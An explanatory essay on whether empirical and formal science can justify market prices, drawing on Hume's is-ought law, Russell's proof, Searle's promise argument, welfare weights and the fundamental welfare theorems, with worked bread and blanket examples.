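# Can science alone justify market prices?

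## What it would take to justify prices by science

A price is the amount of money a buyer pays for one unit of a good. In modern economies most people buy most of their food, clothing and transport, but every society also provides some things without using prices. Families share meals, courts summon jurors, and emergency wards see the sickest patients first. Economists can explain a good deal about how prices form and what happens when governments interfere with them. It is less clear how much these findings help to show that a society ought to use prices, in general or for a particular good.

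A price has several functions. If a shop has forty loaves and sixty people want one, a high enough price determines which forty get one. The money pays the baker, and so affects how many loaves there will be next week. Buyers and sellers also learn from prices about scarcities they would otherwise never hear of. The Austrian economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, illustrated this with tin. If a mine closes or somebody discovers a new use for tin, its price rises, manufacturers use less of it, and the makers of substitutes expand. Hardly any of these people know which event raised the price, and they don't need to know in order to respond to it.

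In *Free to Choose*, the economists Friedman and Friedman (1980) trace the same process through pencils. After a forest fire, wood costs more, so pencils cost more, and a customer who never heard of the fire wears hers down to a shorter stub. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they add that nobody can use prices to inform and motivate people without also affecting who earns what. A seller whose income stayed the same at every price would have no reason to look at prices. So a society that chooses prices for the information in them is also choosing, at least in part, a distribution of income.

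### Four questions about prices

Arguments about prices often run four questions together:

1. Why does this price stand where it does?
2. What would happen if someone raised it, capped it or abolished it?
3. Should people have to pay for this good at all?
4. Should a society have market prices as an institution?

Saying why a price is at a certain level explains the price. Friedman and Friedman point out that the price of oil quadrupled in 1973 because a group of oil-exporting countries had succeeded in fixing a price, not because of a sudden loss of crude or new knowledge about future supplies. In *Economic (e)valuation*, the sociologist Sayer (2020) argues more generally that what people think a thing is worth has some influence on its price, but so do scarcity, the ownership of assets, technology and economic power. Sayer grants that complex economies need something like prices to coordinate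 them, but he denies that we can tell from a price how important or useful a thing is. A complete explanation of the price would not change that.

Long queues formed at American petrol stations in 1974 and 1979, after disturbances in the supply of foreign oil. Friedman and Friedman attribute the queues solely to legal limits on petrol prices, noting that Germany and Japan imported all their oil and had no queues. Three countries make a thin comparison, since they differed in much besides their price laws, but it is the right sort of evidence for a causal claim. If the Friedmans are right, lifting the limits would have ended the queues. Whether the limits were a mistake also depends on how bad it is to wait an hour for petrol compared with being unable to afford it.

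Votes, kidneys and school places all raise the question of whether people should pay for them at all. Economists call some of these goods "merit goods", which CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of a free economics textbook, defines as goods that should be available to everyone on moral grounds, regardless of ability to pay. Because this definition includes a moral judgment, a researcher who measures how many lives a vaccine saves cannot show by that measurement alone that the vaccine is a merit good.

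Market prices as an institution also have rivals. The economic historian Karl Polanyi, whose classification appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), listed three: reciprocal giving, redistribution by a central authority, and production for one's own use. Friedman and Friedman say they know of no society that achieved both prosperity and freedom without voluntary exchange as its dominant principle. If this historical generalisation is right, it matters a great deal, because nearly everyone wants prosperity and freedom. But a dominant principle can have many exceptions, and the Friedmans themselves observe that every society relies on command for some things. The generalisation therefore does not settle whether votes or kidneys should be sold, and someone who accepts it can consistently want market prices for bread but not for votes.

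### Findings, theorems and recommendations

Empirical science can bear on these questions through observation and experiment. An economist might record bread sales before and after a price cap, or pay students to trade tokens in a laboratory. She might also look for a natural experiment, in which two similar populations live under different laws for reasons unrelated to the outcome she is studying.

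Formal science (logic, mathematics, the study of models) derives conclusions from assumptions. Hayek wrote that if somebody had all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, then finding the best use of those means would be a problem "purely one of logic". The answer would already be implicit in the assumptions. Economists have worked out that, in this answer, the rate at which people would swap a little of one good for a little of another must be the same in every use. If a baker would give up two eggs for another cup of flour, and a cook would part with a cup of flour for one egg, then a swap at one and a half eggs leaves both of them better off, so the flour was not yet in its best use. Hayek immediately added that society doesn't actually face this problem, because no single mind ever has all the data, but this objection is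 empirical and doesn't invalidate the derivation.

Observations, predictions and theorems are descriptive claims. They state how things are, were or would be, or what holds in a model. "A cap would empty the shelves by noon" is descriptive even if it turns out to be false. A normative claim states what people ought to do, or what is better or worse, as in "bread ought to be cheap". Some claims are hard to classify, such as "That was a kind thing to do", which seems to both describe and praise. But most sentences about prices are easy to classify, including some that sound like advice. "If you want to get rid of the queues, let the price rise" is a conditional recommendation. It connects a means to a result, and a person can accept it without objecting to queues.

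Theorems about efficiency or fairness are the most likely to cause confusion here, because words like "efficient" and "fair" also express approval. The economist Marc Fleurbaey warns in *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that many results in normative economics are mathematical theorems whose main function is analytical. They clarify what a value commits people to, without implying that anyone must hold it.

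### The two-premise schema

How, then, does a finding get to a recommendation? The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson set out the usual route in *How Could Ethics Matter to Economics?* (2006):

1. Our policy ought to achieve goal *G* and satisfy constraints *C*₁, …, *Cₙ*.
2. Policy *X* satisfies those constraints and achieves *G*.
3. Therefore our policy should be to do *X*.

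The first premise, the value premise, is the normative claim that the argument needs in addition to facts. It comes from ethics or political philosophy, while the second premise comes from economics and other empirical knowledge. Hausman and McPherson compare the economist to a civil engineer, who can tell a government how much power a dam would generate and how much land it would flood but has no special authority on whether the power is worth the land. Hume's law is the thesis that descriptive premises alone never entail a normative conclusion. If it holds, no amount of empirical knowledge will make the value premise unnecessary.

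Take an invented town of 700 households. Bread sells at 2 a loaf, the bakers sell 1,000 loaves a day, and the 100 poorest households buy none. Economists study the town and predict that with the price capped at 1 the bakers would bake only 700 loaves, while people would want 1,300. That gap of 600 loaves is excess demand, and it would mean empty shelves. If the town also issued a ration card for one loaf per household, though, every household would get its loaf. Now fill in the schema:

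1. The town ought to see that every household has bread, without raising taxes.
2. A cap of 1 with a ration card would do that.
3. Therefore the town should cap the price and issue the card.

A second economist accepts these figures but starts from a different value premise, that the town ought to have as much bread as possible. The uncapped price yields 1,000 loaves and the cap 700, so this economist concludes that the town should leave the price alone. Neither economist has made a factual error. The argument "Caps cause shortages, so this cap should go" depends on an unstated premise, roughly that losing 300 loaves matters more than 100 households going without bread.

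Facts can still show that a policy would fail by its supporters' own standard. If the town had proposed the cap without the card, the prediction of empty shelves would have defeated the plan, because the cap would not have got bread to every household, as its supporters wanted. Much of what economists contribute to debates over price controls is argument of this kind, and it can be decisive.

Hausman and McPherson call their schema oversimplified because a policy that achieves its goal may have other effects, good or bad, and because a better policy may exist. The bread example illustrates both points. If the town relaxed its rule against new taxes, it could give the 100 households money for bread and leave the price free. Every household might then have bread, as under the cap with the card, and the bakers would bake more than under the cap. Hausman and McPherson therefore offer a stricter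 version, whose first premise is a complete moral ranking of outcomes and whose second is that the consequences of *X* rank above those of every other policy under serious consideration. This version is valid without being too simple, but they concede that nobody can supply its premises, because no existing moral system is refined enough to yield the ranking and economics cannot predict all the consequences. Governments work with partial rankings of whatever effects stand out. A later section discusses the dispute over whether the two premises stay separate in practice.

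British civil servants work under an official version of this division of labour. The Treasury states that *The Green Book* (2026), the manual UK government departments must follow when appraising spending, does not set objectives and only helps officials compare ways of meeting them. But the method includes some value judgements that are not scientific findings. For example, the manual defines social value as value to UK residents, so a benefit to a farmer in Kenya doesn't count, though this may be a reasonable rule for a national treasury.

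### One blanket and two bidders

Even a value premise so mild that nobody would reject it, such as "put each good where it does the most good", requires a measure of good before economists can apply it. The most common measure starts from willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for a thing. Suppose a trader has one blanket left on a cold night. A rich person bids 50 for it and a poor person bids 20. Their bids depend on how much money each has as well as how much each wants the blanket, so the poor person may be much colder despite bidding less.

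Surplus is the total willingness to pay of those who receive a good, minus the cost of supplying it. The blanket already exists, so we can treat the cost as zero. The surplus is then 50 if the rich bidder gets the blanket and 20 if the poor bidder does. The price doesn't change the surplus. If the rich bidder pays 30, he gains 20 and the trader gains 30, which still adds up to 50. By this standard, the blanket should go to the rich bidder, and an auction would give it to him.

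Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard. A state is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off, by their own preferences, without someone else becoming worse off. Selling the blanket to the rich bidder for 30 and giving it to the poor one are each better for somebody and worse for somebody else, so the standard cannot rank them. However, if the poor person would resell the blanket for 35, both bidders would gain from that trade, and leaving the blanket with her would be inefficient. But after the resale she has the 35, whereas after the auction the trader has the money and she has nothing. Both end states can be efficient, so the standard cannot rank these either.

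According to Fleurbaey's encyclopedia entry, the Pareto principle generally can't be used to judge public policies, because most of them hurt someone. To get around this, the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939 that a change should count as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The rich bidder passes this test because he could give the poor one 25 and still be glad to have the blanket, but he doesn't have to give him anything. Wight (2017), in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, complains that most textbooks use "efficiency" for both ideas and ignore the ethical difference between a trade in which everybody wins and a change in which the winners gain more than the losers lose.

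A welfare weight is the number by which an analyst multiplies one person's gain before adding it to other people's. Ordinary surplus calculations give everyone a weight of 1, so the rich bidder's gain of 50 counts for more than the poor bidder's 20. If the analyst gives the poor bidder's gain a weight of 3, on the ground that money is worth more to her, her 20 becomes 60 and the ranking reverses. Any weight above 2.5 would reverse it, and we cannot tell from the two bids whether the right weight is 1 or 3.

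Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that even a cleverer study of behaviour could not show how much an extra pound adds to a person's wellbeing, at least without strong assumptions. Her choices show how she ranks her options, but not how much she prefers one to another. Suppose her wellbeing rises with the square root of her income, so that an extra pound does less for her the richer she is. If it rose in proportion to her income instead, every extra pound would do the same for her. In both cases she prefers more money to less and makes the same purchases.

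Economists have tried to infer the distances, for instance from how people gamble. Someone who refuses an even chance of winning or losing 100 appears to value the hundred she might gain less than the hundred she might lose, but Hammitt answers that she may simply dislike risk. The legal scholar Matthew Adler and the philosopher John Broome would count gambles as evidence of wellbeing, but to do so they assume that people are neutral about risk to their wellbeing itself. Using happiness surveys also requires assuming that each respondent spaces the points on a 0-to-10 scale evenly and that one person's point equals another's. Even if all this could be settled, a moral question would remain about whether to count equal gains in wellbeing equally, as utilitarians do, or to give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, as prioritarians do.

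Officials who need a weight therefore adopt one. The UK government's Green Book tells analysts to divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power 1.3. Applied to two individuals, the formula gives the poor bidder a weight of 3 relative to the rich one when the rich bidder's income is about 2.3 times as large. The Treasury presents the 1.3 as an estimate from a review of international evidence. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, which covers how to compare present with future benefits, uses 1.0 for how fast extra money loses value as people get richer, and also lists published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. This difference can decide who gets the blanket. If the rich bidder has 2.2 times the poor bidder's income, an exponent of 1.3 turns the poor bidder's 20 into about 56 and she wins, while an exponent of 1.0 turns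 it into 44 and she loses.

American practice has shifted more abruptly. Federal guidance issued in 2023 provided for weights of this kind, but Hammitt reports that the government revoked it in 2025 and returned to its 2003 guidance, which does not endorse them. A federal analyst comparing the same two bids would have had official backing in 2024 for weighting the poor bidder's gain, but not in 2026.

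## Logic: whether an ought can follow from facts alone

Hume's law is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who raised the question in one paragraph at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality start with statements about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". He wrote that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer should explain how it can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Hume said that such a deduction seems inconceivable, but the paragraph doesn't prove it impossible.

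Hume's arguments earlier in the section are about where moral ideas come from. He says that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find passions, motives and thoughts, but you never find the vice until you look into yourself and notice a feeling of disapproval. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, argues that this reasoning is better than its reputation but depends on Hume's theory of meaning, according to which an idea is about whatever both caused it and resembles it. Nothing in the murder resembles the feeling of disapproval, so on this theory the idea of vice can't be about anything in the murder. Philosophers no longer accept the theory, so Millgram suggests that people who take Hume's law for granted may need to argue for it, instead of leaving the burden of proof with its opponents.

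Any such argument has to deal with a dilemma that the logician Arthur Prior published in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book of that name by the philosopher Gillian Russell, tells it with tea-drinking in England and the shooting of New Zealanders. It works just as well with this sentence:

> Either shops in Paris sell bread or we ought to abolish prices.

The sentence "Either shops in Paris sell bread or we ought to abolish prices" could be classed as normative or descriptive. If it is normative, then a normative claim follows from the plain fact that shops in Paris sell bread, because an either-or sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true. If it is descriptive, then it and another descriptive claim, "No shop in Paris sells bread", together entail that we ought to abolish prices. Neither inference would change anyone's mind about prices, but both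 are valid, so Hume's law, which says that no ought follows from facts alone, is false unless somebody can state it more carefully.

### Russell's proof

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell states the law more carefully and proves it. She uses the standard logic of "ought", in which a model is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. One of them is the actual world, and at least one counts as ideal ("superb", in Russell's terms). "Shops in Paris sell bread" is true in the model if they sell bread in the actual world. "Shops in Paris ought to sell bread" is true if they sell bread in every ideal world, whatever they do in the actual one.

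The proof goes as follows:

1. Take a model in which the descriptive premises are true.
2. Leave the worlds and everything that happens in them alone, and change only which worlds count as ideal.
3. The premises are still true, because their truth never depended on which worlds were ideal.
4. If the conclusion is now false, the new model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises don't entail the conclusion.

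Russell also uses this change of ideals to define "normative" and "descriptive". A sentence is normative if changing the ideals can turn it from true to false in at least one model, and descriptive otherwise. The definition doesn't require a list of moral words. "Either we ought to abolish prices or it is not the case that we ought to" contains "ought" twice, but it isn't normative because it is true whatever the ideals are.

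Consider the argument "Markets clear, therefore markets ought to exist". A market clears when buyers want to buy exactly as much at the going price as sellers want to sell. Three worlds are enough to test it:

| | With A as the only ideal world | With C as the only ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| World A (actual): markets exist and clear | ideal | not ideal |
| World B: markets exist, with shortages | not ideal | not ideal |
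| World C: no markets, and every household draws a ration | not ideal | ideal |
| "Markets clear" | true | true |
| "Markets ought to exist" | true | false |

The premise is true in both columns because nothing in the actual world has changed, but the conclusion is true only in the first, so the argument is invalid. Adding more facts of the same kind, such as that markets have made every country richer or that nine people in ten like them, wouldn't make it valid, because world C could still be the ideal one. This shows only that the facts are consistent with preferring C, not that preferring C would be sensible.

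The argument becomes valid if we add the premises that every good ought to go to whoever will pay most for it and that only markets can bring this about. But the first premise is false when C is the only ideal world, because rations go to everybody there. It is the kind of value premise that Hausman and McPherson's schema requires.

Russell's theorem allows descriptive premises to entail a normative conclusion only if, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true however we change the ideals. Prior's first inference meets this condition. If shops in Paris do sell bread, the first half of the either-or sentence makes it true whatever the ideals are. His second inference is not a counterexample to the theorem, because its either-or premise contains a value claim and so isn't descriptive. When no shop in Paris sells bread, that premise can be true only if we ought to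 abolish prices, and a change of ideals can make that false.

For descriptive premises, the theorem's exception applies exactly when the argument is valid, so the theorem doesn't rule out any valid argument. But it does show that if an ought follows from facts alone, it must hold on every choice of ideals that the facts leave possible. If worlds with markets and worlds without them are both possible, no such conclusion can establish which we should prefer.

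An earlier proof, by Restall and Russell (2010) in *Barriers to Consequence*, did not need the exception because it defined normative sentences more narrowly. A sentence counted as normative only if, in *every* model where it was true, changing the ideals or adding new worlds could make it false. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that "Every citizen ought to vote" fails this test, because in a model with no citizens the sentence is automatically true and no change of ideals affects it. "Every shop ought to charge the market price" would fail in the same way, so the 2010 proof would not have covered a typical sentence of economic policy.

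Russell's newer definition requires only one model in which the sentence can break, so it covers both examples. Oddly, "There are no shops" still entails "Every shop ought to charge the market price", but it also entails that every shop ought to give its goods away. Vranas made the same point about citizens and voting, and proposed setting such empty entailments aside.

### Proofs of impossibility

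Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this seems to break Hume's law. If "you ought to do it" entails "you can do it", then "you can't do it" entails "it is not the case that you ought to do it". A descriptive premise then entails a conclusion that looks normative.

Russell accepts that the inference is valid and treats it as another case of her exception. If no possible world contains the act, no ideal world does either. The facts limit which ideals are available, and the conclusion holds on all that remain.

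A proof of impossibility can rule out a recommendation without any value premise. If a flood leaves a town of 700 households with flour for only 500 loaves, the town can't give every household a loaf today, so it is not the case that it ought to. The town could auction the loaves, hold a lottery, or cut them into smaller pieces, but the arithmetic doesn't show which of these it ought to do. Likewise, if the economists who argued that planning without prices is impossible were right, they ruled out the proposal to plan without prices, but they didn't show that anyone ought to plan with prices, or which goods should have them.

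In the standard logic, a stronger impossibility result could establish a recommendation, but only in a limited sense. If every possible world had prices, then every ideal world would have them, and "prices ought to exist" would follow. Vranas used this step from "necessary" to "obligatory" as a counterexample to the 2010 version of the law, and Russell's exception now allows for it. But the same reasoning implies that two and two ought to make four, and that scarcity ought to exist if it is inescapable. An ought of this kind gives us no reason to welcome the thing. The premise is also false of market prices, since families share meals without them.

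Most findings in economics are about costs rather than strict impossibility. If rationing wasted a tenth of the bread, a world with rationing would be poorer but still possible, and the finding alone would not rule it out as an ideal.

### Promises, contracts and chess

John Searle tried to derive an ought from ordinary facts about what somebody said. In Searle (1964), *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, a man named Jones tells Smith that he promises to pay him five dollars, and Searle argues in five steps that Jones ought to pay. Hage (2013), in *Juridical Acts and the Gap between Is and Ought*, revived the argument with contracts in place of promises, which brings it close to the subject of prices. For a customer in a bakery, the steps would be:

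1. The customer said, "I agree to buy ten loaves from you at 2 each."
2. She agreed to pay the baker 20.
3. She placed herself under an obligation to pay 20.
4. She is under an obligation to pay 20.
5. She ought to pay 20.

The steps need further premises, but Searle maintains that none has to be moral. To get from the words to the promise, we need facts about English and about the circumstances, such as that the speaker was conscious and not acting in a play. Promising is by definition a way of taking on an obligation. The last two steps hold "other things being equal", which Searle takes to mean that nobody actually has a reason to offer against the obligation. He also insists that the conclusion is categorical, meaning that Jones ought to pay whether or not he wants anything that paying would get him.

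An obvious objection is that the argument relies on the moral principle that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replies that this principle is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides", because anyone who calls something a promise already grants that, other things being equal, the speaker ought to keep it. He thinks people miss this because they confuse whether somebody ought to keep a promise, which we ask within the institution of promising, with whether we ought to have that institution, which we ask from outside it.

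Even if Searle is right about all of this, the distinction limits what his argument can show about prices. It can show that the buyer ought to pay the agreed price, but not whether bread should be for sale or whether 2 is a fair price for a loaf. Suppose a voter agrees to sell his vote for 50. By the same steps, the buyer would have an obligation to pay, but nobody would take this as a reason to have a market in votes. Most people would probably say the bargain was void from the start. But then other things are not equal, and we have to evaluate the practice before we can finish the derivation. Searle allows that an evaluation is needed once somebody gives a reason against the obligation. People do give such reasons when a price is controversial, as when a baker triples it during a famine.

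It is also doubtful whether the derivation works within the institution. Searle considers the objection that an anthropologist could go through every step while meaning only that, *according to these people*, Jones ought to pay. He answers that such a report is possible but that the steps are also valid when taken literally. However, someone who takes them literally says in her own voice that the customer has an obligation, and she then seems to endorse the practice rather than merely describe it.

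Max Black's counterexample, also from 1964, is about chess. Fischer wants to mate Botwinnik, and the only way to do it is to move the queen. Black concluded that Fischer should therefore move the queen. This "should" seems to mean only that Fischer's aim requires the move. In the same sense, a merchant who wants to corner the bread supply during a famine, and can do it only by burning down the other bakery, should burn it down. We wouldn't accept that conclusion in any other sense. Black's sounds like one that any honest onlooker would have to accept only because we have no objection to winning at chess.

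If so, Black derived a conditional recommendation, that if Fischer wants to checkmate his opponent, he should move the queen. Economists can derive many of these, such as that if you want to get rid of queues, you should let the price rise. We could add the fact that most people in a town want to get rid of the queues. But to drop the "if", we would also need to assume that the town ought to do what most of its people want.

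### Truths built into moral words

Searle's argument depends on the meanings of words as well as on logic. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the example "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife." This inference is analytically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the meanings of the words, but it isn't logically valid, because its form alone doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Adding the definition of "bachelor" as a premise makes it logically valid. Searle can say that his argument works the same way. If we count as ideal a world where customers make agreements and then leave without paying, he could reply that we have misunderstood what an agreement is.

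In *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017), Woods and Maguire turn this into an objection to proofs that rely on changing the ideals. They target Restall and Russell's 2010 proof and a similar one by Daniel Singer, but the objection seems to apply to Russell's later proof too, since it also lets the ideals vary freely. They point out that one can prove a barrier of this kind for almost anything. For example, if each model includes a favoured octopus, then premises that don't depend on the choice of octopus provably never yield new information about it. The mathematics is therefore not specific to ethics, and it shows something about ethics only if the definitions correctly sort sentences into descriptive and normative.

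Woods and Maguire argue that the sorting goes wrong if some moral claims are true by virtue of their concepts. The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau have proposed several such "moral fixed points", including that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. If this is a conceptual truth, no legitimate choice of ideals makes it false. Then a definition like Russell's counts it as descriptive, though it is plainly a moral claim. Combined with the fact that Bob has done nothing except inconvenience you, it also tells you not to torture Bob for it. (Hilary Putnam raised a related doubt about the sorting, from words such as "cruel" that seem to describe and condemn at once.)

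This is a good objection to the idea that logic can settle the is-ought question without taking sides in moral philosophy. Woods and Maguire grant that the proofs succeed if no such conceptual truths constrain the ideals, but moral philosophers would have to determine whether any do.

The objection doesn't much help somebody who wants to justify prices by science, though. The proposed fixed points are about things like torture and the abuse of children, and it is hard to see how claims that obvious could settle whether bread should have a price. Many people who fully understand a more ambitious claim, such as "it is wrong to prevent a sale that both parties want", deny it when the sale is of a vote or a kidney. Defending that claim as a conceptual truth would take a philosophical argument, since no study of markets could show that it was one.

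### Moral naturalism and Sam Harris

Moral naturalists hold that moral properties are natural properties, of the sort that science investigates. The best version of this view relies on discovery rather than definitions. "Water" never meant "H₂O", and people used the word for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, but chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Perhaps goodness will similarly turn out to be the wellbeing of conscious creatures. Then a fact about wellbeing would be a moral fact, and an economist who measured how prices affect wellbeing would be measuring how good those prices are.

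The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris defends a view of this kind in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). He imagines a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. He argues that if anything is bad, this world is, and that any move away from it is an improvement. Which moves lead away from it depends on how minds and societies work, so he concludes that there are right and wrong answers that science can in principle discover. Harris adds that doctors study disease without first proving that health is worth having, so it would be odd to demand that a science of wellbeing first prove that wellbeing is worth having.

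The comparison with medicine is partly fair, because a value premise that everybody accepts, such as the value of health in cancer research, may need no defence in practice. But agreement on a premise doesn't make it a scientific finding. A shared commitment to health also doesn't settle every question doctors face, such as which of two patients should get the last bed.

The comparison with water has a similar limit. "The glass contains H₂O" doesn't entail "the glass contains water" without the premise that water is H₂O. In the same way, "prices increase wellbeing" entails "prices are good" only if we add that whatever increases wellbeing is good. A naturalist can accept this and still hold that the added premise is true, and even a truth about nature. So naturalism doesn't conflict with Hume's law, and the main question is what evidence could support the added premise.

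There was plenty of evidence in the case of water, because its chemical composition explains how it behaves. It is harder to say what the corresponding evidence would be for prices. An instrument that measured the wellbeing of all 700 households in the bread town might show that the total is higher with a free price, but that the worst-off households do better with the cap and the ration card. A naturalist who equates goodness with total wellbeing and one who gives extra weight to the badly off would agree about every reading but disagree about the policy. Harris's imaginary world does not help decide between them, because nobody there has anything to lose, and arguments about prices are difficult largely because some people stand to lose.

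### Truth and evidence

Pigden explains why Hume's law doesn't support the view that values are subjective, or that moral claims are neither true nor false. Hume did compare vice to colours and sounds, which he took to be perceptions in the mind, but he argued for this from the example of murder before he mentioned "is" and "ought". Russell uses methods similar to those in her proof to show that, with suitable exceptions, claims about particular things don't entail claims about everything, and claims about the past don't entail claims about the future. A complete record of bread prices up to today doesn't entail what a loaf will cost tomorrow, but nobody infers from this that tomorrow's price is subjective.

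According to *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis*, Black took Hume to mean that only statements of fact can follow from statements of fact. Unlike Hume's law, this thesis rules out deriving moral claims from facts only if moral claims are not themselves statements of fact.

Many philosophers think that two towns exactly alike in every non-moral respect couldn't differ in how just they were. If so, the non-moral facts about a town fix whether its bread prices are just. Pigden replies that "if the facts are like this, the prices are just" would not be a truth of logic, even if it were a necessary truth, so somebody who knew only the non-moral facts could not deduce that the prices were just.

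All of this concerns deduction, but people reasonably believe many things they can't deduce. If bread prices have risen every winter for twenty years, that is evidence that they will rise next winter. Woods and Maguire note that a purely logical version of Hume's law leaves open whether descriptive evidence could similarly support a moral claim. Anyone who thinks it can needs to explain separately how that support works. A forecaster can compare past forecasts with the prices that followed, but there is no similar record of which prices ought to exist, unless our moral intuitions count as one, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

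Facts do change people's minds about prices. Suppose a study finds that a higher price has halved gin sales. The study will probably lead a temperance campaigner to support the higher price more, and a drinker who sees nothing wrong with gin to support it less. Both may be responding sensibly to the evidence, and their opinions move in opposite directions because they started with different views about gin.

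## Theorems that competitive prices are efficient

The most developed formal case for market prices rests on two results, the first and second fundamental theorems of welfare economics. According to the HET Website, which covers the history of economic thought, the American economist Kenneth Arrow published proofs of both in 1951, and Gerard Debreu proved them independently. Both are about competitive equilibrium, a state in which nobody can influence prices by their own buying or selling, everyone has the goods they like best out of those they can afford, and every market clears. In outline:

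1. Every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.
2. Every Pareto efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium, provided the government first transfers the right amounts of wealth between people.

The first theorem assumes that everything people care about has a market and that, whatever bundle of goods someone has, they would prefer some slightly different one. The second theorem needs further assumptions, chiefly that someone who likes two bundles equally never likes a mixture of them less, and that producers' average costs don't fall as they produce more.

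### The proof of the first theorem

Suppose an economy is in competitive equilibrium and somebody proposes a different division of the same goods, one that at least one person prefers and nobody likes less.

1. The person who likes her new bundle better could not have afforded it, or she would have bought it already. So it costs more than her old one.
2. Nobody else's new bundle costs less than their old one. If it did, they could have bought it and spent the change on something better still.
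3. At market prices, then, the new bundles together cost more than the old ones.
4. But they consist of the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the same. The proposal is therefore impossible.

If the proposal also changes what firms produce, the proof uses the additional fact that each firm already makes as much profit as it can at these prices. No other production plan would therefore increase the value of the firm's output minus the cost of its inputs.

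A critic of markets has no reason to doubt the mathematics of these theorems. Pennanen (2026), in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, gives a proof of this kind and notes that the assumption about satisfaction can be very weak. Kaliszyk and Parsert (2018), in *Formal Microeconomic Foundations and the First Welfare Theorem*, wrote a version that a computer can check and found more precise assumptions than economists usually state.

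The theorem doesn't imply that a real market will reach equilibrium. Pennanen also considers traders who meet in repeated auctions and always bid exactly what a trade is worth to them. He proves that, under his assumptions, their holdings and prices can settle only at competitive equilibria. However, these are equilibria for the holdings people have by then, which early trades at other prices may have changed. Who ends up with what in this model can therefore depend on the order of events as well as on what people started with.

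### Two people, ten loaves and ten cheeses

Ruth and Sam share ten loaves and ten cheeses. Each person's utility (a number that is higher for bundles they like better) equals their number of loaves times their number of cheeses. Someone with these tastes does best by spending half their wealth on each good. The notation (10, 8) means ten loaves and eight cheeses.

Suppose Ruth starts with 10 loaves and 8 cheeses, and Sam with no loaves and 2 cheeses, so their utilities are 80 and 0. If a loaf trades for two cheeses, they want 15 cheeses in total, but only 10 exist. If a loaf trades for one cheese, Ruth's holdings are worth 18 cheeses and she wants 9 of each good, while Sam's are worth 2 cheeses and he wants 1 of each. Ruth sells Sam one loaf for one cheese, both markets clear, and their utilities rise to 81 and 1.

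We can check the theorem. At these prices, the cheapest bundle that gives Ruth a utility of 81 costs 18, and any bundle that gives Sam more than 1 costs more than 2. Together, the two bundles would cost more than 20, but all the available bread and cheese costs exactly 20.

Now suppose Ruth starts with all the bread and Sam with all the cheese. The price is again one for one, and they swap five loaves for five cheeses, so each ends up with five of each and a utility of 25. This result is also efficient. Every other split in which Ruth has as many loaves as cheeses is efficient too, including the one that gives her everything, and the theorem provides no way to choose among them.

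Pareto efficiency doesn't even rank every efficient split above every inefficient one. If Ruth has (6, 4) and Sam has (4, 6), each has a utility of 24. This split is inefficient, because swapping a loaf for a cheese would give them 25 each. But moving from it to the efficient split of (9, 9) for Ruth and (1, 1) for Sam would not be a Pareto improvement, because Sam's utility would fall from 24 to 1. Anyone who says the efficient split must be better because it is efficient has added a premise of their own.

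### From efficient to good

Economists have long disputed whether "efficient" is itself a value judgement. Hands (2013), in *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*, recounts Blaug's insistence that it is. Chris Archibald had argued in 1959 that the theorems only describe how well different arrangements satisfy the wants people have, and Pieter Hennipman made the same case against Blaug in the 1990s. On this view, any advice based on the theorems is conditional on accepting the satisfaction of those wants as a goal. Hands thinks Blaug and Hennipman often talked past each other. Hennipman seems right about the theorems, since their proofs contain no value premises, but he also granted that economists use them to judge what governments should do, which does require several value premises.

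One assumption is that it is good for people to get what they prefer. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, report that its defenders usually ask who could judge an individual's needs better than that individual. This is a good reason to distrust officials who claim to know better. But, as Hands notes, being free to choose is different from always choosing what is in one's interest. Some preferences are also bad for other people. Hennipman himself wrote that one "may very well prefer an inefficient to an efficient Gestapo".

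Somebody also has to decide which preferences count. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, compares a man who dislikes factory smoke on his land with one who can't bear the thought of heathenism in Central Africa. The two dislikes are formally the same, and Arrow says counting one and ignoring the other is a value judgement.

A second premise is the Pareto principle, that a change is an improvement if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the old state. This is about as weak as a useful value premise can be. Utilitarians accept it, and so can most egalitarians. Derek Parfit, in an objection discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complained that egalitarians must see something good in making the rich poorer even when nobody gains. An egalitarian can admit this and still think the change bad on balance. In *Economics and ethics*, Hausman and McPherson (1998)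 name liberty, justice and equality as other values by which people appraise economic institutions. A person can hold all of these and still be glad when Ruth and Sam swap a loaf for a cheese.

Critics have tried to show that the Pareto principle is more controversial than it looks. Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics Cannot Isolate Itself from Political Theory*, proves that if people care only about their own goods, one person can grow richer without limit while everyone else's wealth stays the same, and every step is a Pareto improvement. If others mind the growing gap, the steps are no longer Pareto improvements. Markey-Towler argues that somebody will then object to almost any change, so the principle will hardly ever apply. This second claim depends on what people actually mind, so a survey would test it better than a proof.

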